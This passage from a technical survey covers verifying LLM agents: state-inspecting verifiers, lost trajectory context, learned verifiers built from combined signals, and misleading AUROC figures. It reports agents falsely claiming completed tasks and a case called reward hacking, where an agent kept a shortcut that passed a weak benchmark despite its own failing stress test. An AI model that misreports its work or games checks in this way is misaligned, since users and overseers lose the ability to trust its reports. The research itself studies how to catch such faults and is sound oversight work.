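Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, explains why better reasoning can't close this gap. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent sees the same timeout it would see if the payment had failed. It can't work out from the timeout which of these happened, so it has to query the payment system. In Wang's experiments with three families of models, an interface that let the agent check the resulting state reduced false claims of completion by 27.8 percentage points, though the benefit varied widely between models.

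*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sauron, a verifier that inspects both the final state of the environment and the agent's trajectory. An investigating model searches them in small pieces and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate check looks up each source and rejects any claim its source doesn't support. Sauron then uses only the claims that passed to decide whether the agent met each criterion.

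In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a savings report, and the assistant replies that it has done the update. The saved report lists $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the assistant had retrieved gives $1,832.48. A judge that reads only the reply, or only the report with its plausible total, would miss the error. A verifier can detect it only by comparing the report with the account data in the trajectory.

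Sanayei and colleagues tested five verifiers, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 such episodes with 2,586 human-labelled criteria. The table gives the F1 for detecting unmet criteria, which is high only if a verifier finds most of them and rarely flags a criterion that the agent met.

| Verifier | What it can inspect besides the agent's reply | F1 | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | $0.76 |
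| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trajectory | 0.52 | $2.35 |
| Archipelago | State | 0.92 | $20.58 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | $3.88 |
| Sauron | State and trajectory | 0.96 | $2.98 |

Inspecting the state accounts for most of the improvement over a judge that reads only the reply. But access to the state isn't enough, since Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect everything and came last.

A second test used 637 pairs of runs, each a clean run and a copy with a planted fault, such as an invented claim or a write that silently failed. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. Given only the reply, Autorubric flagged 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones, which is worse than chance. When it also received the full trajectory, it flagged 84% and 13%. But on faults where the agent's claims contradicted the final state, it still flagged clean runs far more often than faulty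 ones, because it didn't have access to that state.

All the episodes came from one agent in a simulated personal-assistant environment, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. Sauron's remaining mistakes were 65 criteria on which it disagreed with the human labels. In all but three cases, the disagreement was over how to read the criterion rather than over the evidence. In 48 of them, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did.

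Sun and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Verifier checks an agent's claims after a run, in the environment the run left behind, and also limits how much the agent's own account counts as evidence. One model writes the requirements from the task alone, so the agent can't replace the real goal with an easier one. If only the agent's recorded tool calls support the final result, the system withholds approval.

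The system also found a fault that the benchmark missed. An agent had to write a fast function that computes a particular property of a matrix and satisfies a stated numerical check. For two-by-two matrices, the agent used a shortcut that fails when the entries differ enormously in size. The benchmark checked correctness on only one ordinary matrix of each size and gave the function full marks. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the function failed the stated check. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the benchmark without doing the task. It could also be an ordinary numerical bug, although the agent kept the shortcut after its own late stress test showed the same kind of failure.

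Direct checks can mislead, too. Agent-as-a-Verifier failed to pick a passing attempt on six of the command-line tasks described earlier. On two, it approved a failed run because it had tested the result against files the agent had produced. On two others, it rejected the only successful run after reading one clause of the task too literally. On the last two, it couldn't run the necessary check in its test environment. When the verifier supervised an agent during its work, the agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long.

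The evidence a verifier needs depends on the type of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 44 runs in which a verifier had wrongly approved something. The problem began with a wrong decision in 16 runs, an invented fact in 16, information garbled in a handover in six, a misread observation in four and a faulty task description in two. To catch an invented fact, the verifier has to check its source, and to catch a misread observation, it has to look at the environment again. If the task description is wrong, it has to go back to the user's request. In the duck-egg plan, recalculating 16 − 3 catches a wrong subtraction, but it can't reveal that the woman eats four eggs instead of three.

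### What a summary leaves out

A planner that delegates a subtask usually gets back only the executor's result, and many long-running agents compress their earlier steps to save space. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how missing parts of the record affect verifiers. Using seven models and four ways of prompting them, they showed each verifier the same recorded runs from four benchmarks twice, first in full and then with part of the record hidden. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong, or that the verifier could no longer reach, when it saw the reduced record.

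| What the verifier no longer sees | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| The individual steps inside a combined action | 31.0% |
| The work of a sub-agent, apart from its result | 30.9% |
| The earlier history of the run | 20.3% |

These figures leave out wrong verdicts that the change might have corrected, so they don't measure the overall drop in accuracy. They do isolate the effect of the missing record, because the run, the task and the verifier stayed the same. When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored the hidden steps, 85.5% of the verdicts that had become wrong were correct again, while 5.2% of those that had stayed correct became wrong.

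When they failed, verifiers prompted only for a verdict tended to give a wrong one, while those prompted to list their evidence first more often declined to decide. Declining is easier to handle because a learned verifier can treat "not enough evidence" as a separate feature, whereas a wrong verdict looks the same as a right one.

The middle row of the table describes the usual position of a subtask verifier, which receives an executor's output but not the trajectory that produced it. When Sanayei and colleagues put the full trajectory into Sauron's prompt instead of letting it search the trajectory, F1 rose by only 0.01 and the cost tripled. When they removed access to the trajectory, F1 fell by 0.15. A system can therefore keep its summaries short, as long as it stores the full record where the verifier can search it.

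## Training a verifier on combined signals

Token probabilities, agreement and judge scores each miss some kinds of error, so developers often give a learned verifier several of them as inputs. Training on labelled outputs determines how much weight the verifier gives each signal.

### From recorded runs to a fitted classifier

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run the executors on tasks like those the system will face, with the same models, prompts and sampling settings.
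2. Record the features of every output.
3. Label every output as correct or incorrect.
4. Divide the tasks into three groups, for training, calibration and testing.
5. Fit a classifier to the outputs in the training group.
6. Adjust its probabilities on the calibration group, then measure its performance once on the test group.

The verifier's features may include only information that is available when the system decides whether to pass an output on. *LLM Microscope* (2025), which trains a classifier to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question is correct, uses the reference answer to make the training labels but keeps it out of the classifier's input. Less obvious leaks are easy to introduce. For example, whether the next executor reported an error would be an informative feature, but it isn't known until after that decision.

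The developer has to split the data by task because outputs from the same task resemble each other. The four duck-egg outputs, for example, share numbers and difficulty. If the developer randomly assigned 80% of individual outputs to training, a test output from a four-subtask plan would have a 99% chance that at least one of the other three was in the training set. The verifier could then score well by recognising the problem. Repeated attempts at one subtask have to stay together for the same reason.

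Fitting a logistic regression means choosing the weights that minimise the average log loss,

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where p is the predicted probability and y is the label. A prediction of 0.88 costs 0.13 if the output is correct and 2.1 if it isn't, so confident mistakes dominate the fit.

The fitted probabilities can still be wrong, perhaps because the classifier overfits the training data or because the developer added extra failures to it. Calibration corrects them by fitting a second, simpler curve that maps scores to observed success rates. If outputs that score about 0.88 in the calibration group succeed 75% of the time, the system should use 0.75 instead.

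### Three signals in one equation

Suppose training produced these invented weights, with the judge's verdict coded 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

z = −3 + token confidence + 2 × agreement + 2.5 × judge verdict

As in a linear probe, σ(z) turns z into a probability. The table applies the equation to possible outputs of the first duck-egg subtraction.

| Output | Token confidence | Agreement | Judge | z | Probability correct |
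|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.90 | 0.8 | Pass | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 13 | 0.90 | 0.8 | Fail | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.2 | Pass | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.2 | Fail | −1.69 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.0 | Pass | 2.4 | 0.92 |

The last row shows the executor that counts the muffin eggs as eaten and repeats this mistake every time. All three signals are wrong at once, so the incorrect answer, 9, scores higher than the correct answer, 13.

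A pass from the judge multiplies the odds of correctness by e²·⁵, or about 12, whatever the other signals are. If approval should count for less when the repeats disagree, a developer can add the product of the two signals as a fourth feature or switch to a random forest. A random forest averages many decision trees, each a sequence of questions such as "is agreement above 0.6?" fitted to a random sample of the data. It learns such combinations without an added feature but usually needs more examples.

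### VeriLA's 26 features

Sung and colleagues trained VeriLA's verifier on plans like the duck-egg one. GPT-4o wrote the plans, carried out the subtasks and judged the outputs. The problems came from GSM8K and three datasets in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests: Date Understanding, Object Counting and Multi-Step Arithmetic. Plans averaged 2.5 to 5.6 subtasks, depending on the dataset. The verifier used 26 features in five groups.

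| Group | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The executor's stated confidence, averages based on its token probabilities, and the confidence of a separate GPT-4o evaluator |
| Consistency | Agreement with five repeated attempts, and the average confidence of selected repeats |
| Agent criteria | A judge's score for each criterion, such as accuracy, format and sufficient context |
| Subtask type | Which kind of subtask it is, such as "subtract" or "filter" |
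| Plan structure | How many subtasks feed into this one, and how far it is from the start |

Sung and colleagues average confidence only over repeats "identified as correct", and they don't explain how they identified them. If they used the labels, the answer leaked into the features, but they probably meant repeats that matched the original output.

Three crowdworkers labelled each of 1,975 GSM8K subtasks from 497 problems. Their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.41), so Sung and colleagues kept only the 973 subtasks with unanimous labels. They labelled the other three datasets themselves, which added about 1,400 subtasks.

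They then trained a separate verifier for each dataset and compared eight types of classifier using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set for a model trained on the rest. A random forest with 100 trees had the highest average accuracy, 0.88. Accuracy was similar across most types of subtask but lower for "identify operands" on GSM8K, where executors often got the format wrong.

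An ablation removed one group of features at a time. Accuracy fell most without the judge's scores on the criteria and hardly at all without the consistency features. The judge's scores likely mattered most in part because the annotators labeled outputs using the same written criteria as the judge.

### Disputed labels, filtered plans and the missing baseline

The 0.88 is hard to interpret, mainly because disputed GSM8K subtasks were left out of both the training and test data, so the verifier was never tested on the cases that people found hard. If, for example, it was right on 88% of the unanimous subtasks and would have been right on 60% of the others, its accuracy on all 1,975 would be about 74%.

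Keeping only unanimous labels can also greatly increase the share of the more common label. In an extreme case, three annotators ignore the output and each answer "correct" at random 70% of the time. All three say "correct" for 34.3% of outputs and "incorrect" for 2.7%, so 93% of the unanimous labels are "correct". A verifier that accepts every output would match 93% of these labels, even though they contain no information about whether the outputs are correct.

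Sung and colleagues' random forest has an accuracy of 0.88, but they report neither the share of outputs that were correct nor the accuracy of always predicting the more common label. Accepting every output would be just as accurate if 88% of them were correct, while 0.88 would be a strong result if only half were. The ablation chart includes a classifier that uses only the type of subtask, which could have served as a baseline, but the chart shows bars without values.

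The reported kappa doesn't quite fit the number of subtasks kept, either. With three annotators and a yes-or-no label, a kappa of 0.41 means that all three agreed on at least 56% of the subtasks, or about 1,100, but only 973 were kept. The annotators may have had a third option, or another filter may have removed the rest.

Sung and colleagues removed invalid plans by hand, such as those with a missing dependency, the wrong agent or faulty instructions. A deployed system has nobody to do this. If the planner wrote "subtract the eggs eaten from the price", an executor could do exactly that and return a useless number. The reported accuracy doesn't show how the verifier would score that output.

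It is also unclear whether Sung and colleagues kept all the subtasks of a problem in the same split when they divided the data for the verifiers. They held out whole problems only to test the plan-level scores, and they list no held-out problems for GSM8K.

### From subtask scores to a plan score

Sung and colleagues tested six rules for turning subtask scores into one score for the plan. The two simplest take the minimum and the mean. The other four are means that give more weight to subtasks near the start of the plan (source distance), near its end (sink distance), with many incoming arrows (in-degree) or with many outgoing arrows (out-degree).

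Suppose the verifier gives the four duck-egg subtasks scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The second score is low because that subtask returned 12. The distance rules divide each subtask's score by its distance, so the table counts distances from 1 to avoid dividing by zero.

| Rule | Weights of subtasks 1 to 4 | Plan score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Lowest score only | 0.20 |
| Mean | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 |
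| Source distance | 1, ½, ½, ½ | 0.74 |
| Sink distance | ½, ⅓, ½, 1 | 0.78 |
| In-degree | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0.72 |
| Out-degree | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 0.74 |

Only the minimum clearly indicates a problem. The out-degree rule gives the final multiplication no weight because no arrow leaves it, so the plan score wouldn't drop even if that step were certain to be wrong. Sung and colleagues still suggest the mean and out-degree as defaults because these performed most consistently across the datasets. They didn't test the product of the scores, which is 0.13 here and would be the probability that every subtask is right if errors were independent.

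To compare the rules, Sung and colleagues ranked plans from most to least suspicious and plotted the share of failed plans a reviewer would have found after checking each share of the list. No rule was best on every dataset. Of the rules, sink distance needed the fewest checks to find every failure in Object Counting and the most in Date Understanding. A rule's usefulness depends on how far its curve lies above the diagonal. Sung and colleagues instead take the upward slope of every curve as a sign that the rules are useful, but a cumulative count rises even if the plans are in random order. Small differences between the rules also mean little in the other three datasets, which have only 31 to 40 held-out problems each.

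### Why correlated signals add little

A second signal helps to the extent that it is wrong on different outputs. Suppose k signals each have an AUROC of 0.75 and their scores follow bell curves of equal width for correct and incorrect outputs. Let d be the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between any two signals among outputs with the same label. The best weighted sum then has

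combined d = d × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)), with AUROC = Φ(combined d ÷ √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction under the root is the same as Kohli's effective number of judges.

| Correlation ρ | AUROC of two signals | AUROC of ten signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ten signals with a correlation of 0.5 provide slightly less information than two independent ones. Many of the features in a verifier like VeriLA are correlated. Mean token probability and mean entropy come from the same token distributions, and an executor that assigns a low probability to a digit will also vary it between attempts.

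Signals from the same source can still differ enough to be worth combining. When a model outputs "95" as its confidence, it also assigns probabilities to the other digits it could have written. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses these probabilities to turn the stated number into a finer-grained score, and finds that the score contains information that the ordinary token probabilities don't. Mehta, by contrast, gained nothing by adding stated confidence to agreement.

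Correlation between features also makes ablations misleading. If two features carry the same information, removing either one doesn't make the verifier less accurate, even if removing both would ruin it. The small effect of removing VeriLA's consistency features may therefore mean only that other features carry the same information.

Some methods also count duplicated evidence twice. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds by a separate factor for each signal, as if the signals were independent once the label is known. If a developer entered the judge's verdict twice in the duck-egg example, naive Bayes would add 2.5 to z twice, and the probability for the output with a z of 2.0 would rise from 0.88 to 0.99 without any new evidence. Logistic regression avoids this by dividing the weight between the two copies, so its individual weights don't reliably show which signals matter.

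### UQLM and the best single signal

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) compared token, agreement and judge scores with a combination of all three. They put 1,000 questions from each of six datasets to Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 and sampled 15 further answers per question. The same two models acted as judges and had to reply "correct", "incorrect" or "I am not sure" without reasoning.

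The combination is a weighted average of the signals, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. An optimiser uses labelled answers to choose the weights, in this case to maximise F1 for identifying correct answers. The table shows results for Gemini on questions the optimiser hadn't used.

| Dataset | Best token score | Best agreement score | Best judge | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
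| NQ-Open (search questions) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The combination beat the best single score only on GSM8K, tied with it on two datasets, and lost to it on three. Giving that score all the weight would have matched its performance on the tuning data, so the combination's losses come from weights that fitted the tuning questions better than new ones.

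The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the combination, because it uses the best single score for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. For example, the lowest token probability was the best token score on NQ-Open but one of the weakest scores of any kind on GSM8K. A developer who doesn't know in advance which signal will work may reasonably prefer a combination that is usually close to the best single score.

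A later version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* covers four models and is more favourable to combining scores. The combination beat the best single score in 18 of 24 comparisons by AUROC and 16 of 24 by F1. Agreement scores based on whether answers contradict or imply each other did well on their own but poorly when a model's answers hardly varied.

Judges were the weakest signal in the first version of the study but contributed most in VeriLA. On SVAMP, the best judge had an F1 of 0.60. Gemini got about 70% of those questions right, so accepting every answer would have scored 0.82. VeriLA's judge was a newer model that received written criteria, examples and the executor's context, so the two results probably reflect how the developers used their judges more than how well judges work in general.

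With the same relative weights, the weighted average and the logistic equation rank all outputs identically, but only the logistic score is meant to be a probability. For example, if the invented weights 1, 2 and 2.5 are divided by their sum, 5.5, the output with a z of 2.0 gets an average of 0.91, and z is −3 + 5.5 times that average. However, Bouchard and Chauhan found that a fitted logistic regression did worse than most of the scores it combined. They don't explain why or give figures.

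Their software, described in *UQLM* (2025), also offers default weights for developers without labelled answers. The default combines two agreement scores with the executor's judgement of its own answer.

### Weaver and the cost of labels

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, present Weaver, which learns most of its weights from how often verifiers agree with each other. A simplified case with three verifiers shows why this can work. The verifiers vote on the same outputs and make independent errors, and each is as accurate on correct outputs as on incorrect ones. If c is twice a verifier's accuracy minus 1, then for any two verifiers, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their c values.

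Verifiers that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time have c values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first agrees with the second on 74% of outputs and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%. The corresponding products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A developer who sees only the votes can calculate

c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64,

so c₁ is 0.8 and the first verifier's accuracy is 90%. The equation also allows −0.8, which is why the method has to assume that most verifiers beat chance.

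These accuracies determine how much weight each verifier's vote gets. If only the 90% verifier approves an output and the 80% and 70% verifiers reject it, a simple majority vote would reject it two to one. With weighted votes, if half of all outputs are correct, the probability that this one is correct is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.49.

Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect outputs. It uses a few labelled questions to estimate the share of correct answers and to turn the verifiers' scores into votes. In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and Weaver used 33 reward models and judges to pick one answer to each question.

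| How the system picked an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Reward model ranked highest on a public leaderboard | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

Combining verifiers helped only with suitable weights. A plain average did worse than the single top-ranked model, though that model wasn't necessarily the best one for these questions. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues started with the verifier that was best for these questions and added others in order of accuracy, the combination improved on it by up to 8.5%, but later additions helped less and less.

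Logistic regression could also find good weights, but it needed far more labels. With labels for every test question, which no real system has, weighted combinations beat the plain average of all the verifiers by up to 11.2 percentage points. With labels for 1% of questions, logistic regression picked a correct answer on 70.5% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH500, less than the 78.0% achieved by always taking the first answer. On a graduate-level science set, it improved from 55.9% with 1% of the labels to 69.8% with 20%, close to Weaver's 72.1%.

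Weaver's ablations give inconsistent results on how many labels it needs. In one, it reached 84.5% accuracy with 1% of the questions labelled and needed 5% to reach 87.5%. In another, it reached 87.5% with 1%. Labelling 1% still means grading 100 answers to each of five to ten questions. The results also depended on discarding verifiers that gave almost every answer the same verdict. Accuracy on the science set was 52.0% without this step. The best rule for choosing which verifiers to discard differed between datasets.

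The independence assumption is doubtful because language models often make the same mistakes. Verifiers that share errors agree more often, which can lead Weaver to overestimate their accuracy. Good verifiers should also correlate because they respond to the same correct answers. If half the answers are correct, two verifiers with independent errors that are each right 80% of the time have a correlation of 0.36. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report average correlations of only 0.02 to 0.04 between the verifiers' scores and take this as a sign of diversity, but such low values suggest that many of the 33 verifiers carried little information about individual answers.

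Weaver only has to rank answers. Counting the same evidence twice can make its probabilities too extreme without changing the ranking, so a subtask verifier built this way would need to be calibrated on more labelled outputs.

### Features or the text itself

Instead of computing features, a developer can fine-tune a language model to read the subtask and the output and return the probability that the output is correct, as Cobbe and colleagues did for whole solutions. Such a model can learn to recognise that 12 is the wrong answer to 16 − 3, even if the executor was confident, repeated runs gave the same answer and a judge model approved it. A feature-based classifier can't do this because its input doesn't include the answer itself.

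The text model has far more parameters to fit, so it generally needs more labelled outputs. VeriLA's random forests were trained on between 211 and 778 subtasks per dataset. They also let a developer see which scores were low, for example that an output failed on format but not on accuracy. Their main drawback is the extra computation after training, since every new output needs five repeated attempts and at least one judge call before the classifier can run.

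Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined the two approaches. They ran all of Weaver's verifiers once, then trained a text model with about 400 million parameters to predict the combined score from the question and answer alone. This model replaced 33 verifier calls per answer and kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They report that it cut the computation for verification by 99.97%, but their totals for 100 answers fell from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs, a cut of about 97%.

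The small model was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but the Weaver paper does not state whether all 100 answers to a question stayed on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the model could have learned which answer to prefer for each question, and its accuracy on new questions would be lower than its test accuracy. The model also learned from Weaver's scores rather than from verified labels, so it learned the 33 verifiers' mistakes where they were wrong together.

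## What the performance figures measure

Most of the verifiers and signals in the previous sections are reported with an AUROC, which measures how often a correct output scores higher than an incorrect one. In a typical test, the two outputs being compared nearly always come from different tasks. A verifier can therefore reach a high AUROC by scoring easy tasks above hard ones, even if it can't tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Some of the probes on hidden states did this.

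### Two verifiers on ten attempts

Suppose an executor attempts an easy subtask five times and a hard one five times. It gets the easy one right four times and the hard one once. Two verifiers, A and B, score all ten outputs.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy subtask: label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy subtask: A's score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
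| Easy subtask: B's score | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Hard subtask: label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard subtask: A's score | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Hard subtask: B's score | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Pairing each of the five correct outputs with each of the five incorrect ones gives 25 pairs. In 16 of them, the correct output is from the easy subtask and the incorrect one is from the hard subtask, and verifier A scores the correct output higher every time. In one pair, the correct output is from the hard subtask and the incorrect one is from the easy subtask, and A ranks them wrongly, scoring them 0.25 and 0.85. The other eight pairs compare attempts at the same subtask, and A ranks four of them correctly and four wrongly. Its AUROC is therefore 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80 over all pairs, but only 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50, the same as chance, over same-subtask pairs.

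B ranks all eight same-subtask pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1.00 on those pairs. But it scores answers to the hard subtask too high and misorders eight of the 16 easy-against-hard pairs, so its overall AUROC is 17 ÷ 25 = 0.68. A developer who saw only the overall figures would choose A. If the verifiers were used to pick the best of five attempts at each subtask, though, A would pick a wrong answer to the hard subtask, while B would pick a right answer to both. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling questions of unequal difficulty can reverse the order of two methods in this way. It relates the effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data.

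The share of pairs that compare attempts at the same subtask shrinks as a test includes more subtasks. With 50 easy and 50 hard subtasks like these, it would be only 400 of 62,500 pairs, or 0.6%.

### Four kinds of AUROC

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* distinguishes four versions of the measure. The agents in this study state their confidence at every step, and each step gets the same label as the whole run.

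| AUROC | Which scores it compares | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Task difficulty, the quality of the attempt, position in the run |
| Between-task | The same steps, with every score replaced by the mean for its task | Task difficulty |
| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed runs at the same task | The quality of the attempt, position in the run |
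| Depth-matched | Steps with the same number, in successful and failed runs at the same task | The quality of the attempt |

A step's position in a run affects AUROC because failing agents often continue until they reach a step limit. Suppose a successful run takes five steps and a failed run at the same task takes 30. A score that drops by one at every step, regardless of what the agent does, has a within-task AUROC of 0.92, because most steps of the failed run come later than any step of the successful one. Comparing only steps with the same number makes every pair tie, and the AUROC falls to 0.50. A verifier that scores one finished output per subtask has no step numbers to use, but the length of the output can have a similar effect.

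For a verifier that gives each run one score, the pooled figure is a weighted average:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × cross-task,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the cross-task figure covers all other pairs. For verifier A, w is 8 ÷ 25, and the formula gives 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80. In the main collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, w was at most 0.0007. With one attempt per task it is zero, so, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* points out, a pooled AUROC from such a test can't establish that a predictor knows anything about the attempt.

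### How far difficulty and length go on their own

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how high a pooled AUROC can get without any information about the run being scored. They scored each of 80,036 software runs by how often the same model had failed in its other runs at the same task. This gave an AUROC of 0.945, slightly above the 0.85 to 0.94 that published failure predictors often report. The method can't be used on a task with no other runs, but cruder information also predicts failure. On a collection of 134 tasks from ten domains, a difficulty tier and a domain label gave 0.826, while predictors that used the early part of the run got 0.732 to 0.752.

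In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 runs by coding agents to test whether successful runs could be distinguished from failed runs at the same task. They made their main predictions after 20,000 tokens, by which point agents had run tests in 88% of the runs still active in the largest collection. They trained a small language model on pairs of one successful and one failed run at the same task, so that it could not rely on task difficulty. Its within-task AUROC was 0.50, equivalent to chance, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.51. They also measured how much the agent's edits overlapped with the reference solution, which a deployed verifier would not have. Even at the end of a run, this overlap separated successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.62.

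Other data do contain a within-task signal. On the 80,036 software runs, a predictor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Among 17 models on the collection of 134 tasks, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, which suggests that strong agents' failures are harder to recognise. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, the early signal came mostly from three of 22 mathematics problems. In two of them, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

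The length of a run is an unreliable substitute for such evidence. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that failed runs are longer than successful ones among runs of a single agent, but often shorter among runs of different agents on the same task.

The placement of checkpoints can also leak a run's final length into a test. A checkpoint "a quarter of the way through the run" depends on that length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. A predictor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt scored 0.63 at such a checkpoint but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns, although it saw about as much of the run in both cases. A predictor using only final length scored 0.61.

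The labels can favour short outputs too. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared eight confidence signals under seven ways of deciding whether an answer is correct. Some of these labelling methods count the words an answer shares with a reference, which penalises long answers. Sequence log-probability, one of the signals, also penalises long answers, so it looked better under those labels than it was. Answer length alone was competitive under the same labels but came last when a judge model supplied the labels.

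### Training an agent on its own outcomes

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to state how likely it was to finish its task. The agent worked in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). At each step it wrote an action and a number from 0 to 100, which the training code rescaled to a confidence c between 0 and 1. When the run ended, the code gave every step the reward

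1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent earns most by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.2, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, stating 0 earns 0.80 and stating 0.5 earns 0.75. A smaller term rewarded a well-formed number. Some versions added another, which either discouraged extreme confidences or rewarded confidences that differed from the average for the task.

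In the first experiments, the model learned from recordings of the untrained agent, with one run per task. It never acted on its own outputs. The table gives the pooled AUROC on held-out recordings. For entropy, the AUROC treats low values as predictions of success.

| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
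| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for both | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Token entropy after training | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |

Training clearly improved the stated confidence, and the 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But a regression using only step number and output length predicted success better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After adjustment for these two variables, the trained confidence still beat chance in all three environments, while the untrained confidence fell to roughly chance (0.48 to 0.53). The model therefore learned something beyond step number and output length. This could still be task difficulty, which a test with one run per task cannot separate from the quality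 of the attempt.

The exact form of the reward for accurate confidence made little difference. Training with six versions of it gave results of 0.82 to 0.88 on WebShop, compared with 0.56 for training without any such reward.

Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments. On ALFWorld, it also predicted success better than stated confidence did after training, with or without the adjustment, so a developer with access to token probabilities would have gained nothing there from the training. Training also made entropy a less reliable predictor. Token distributions became much sharper, with mean entropy on ALFWorld falling from 0.145 to 0.025. On TextWorld and WebShop, entropy's AUROC dropped below 0.5, so entropy tended to be lower on steps from failed runs than on steps from successful ones. A learned verifier fitted to entropy before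 such an update would afterwards tend to score steps from failed runs higher.

In the second set of experiments, the agent learned from its own live runs on ALFWorld. In each of 120 rounds it attempted four tasks six times each, and the training reinforced steps according to

(Y − average Y for the task) + (r − average r for the task),

where r is the step's reward for its stated confidence. With several runs per task, the study could compute all four AUROCs. The next table compares the untrained agent with four trained versions, which differed in the details of their reward, on 128 new tasks.

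| Measure | Untrained | Trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Depth-matched AUROC, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
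| Success rate of the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

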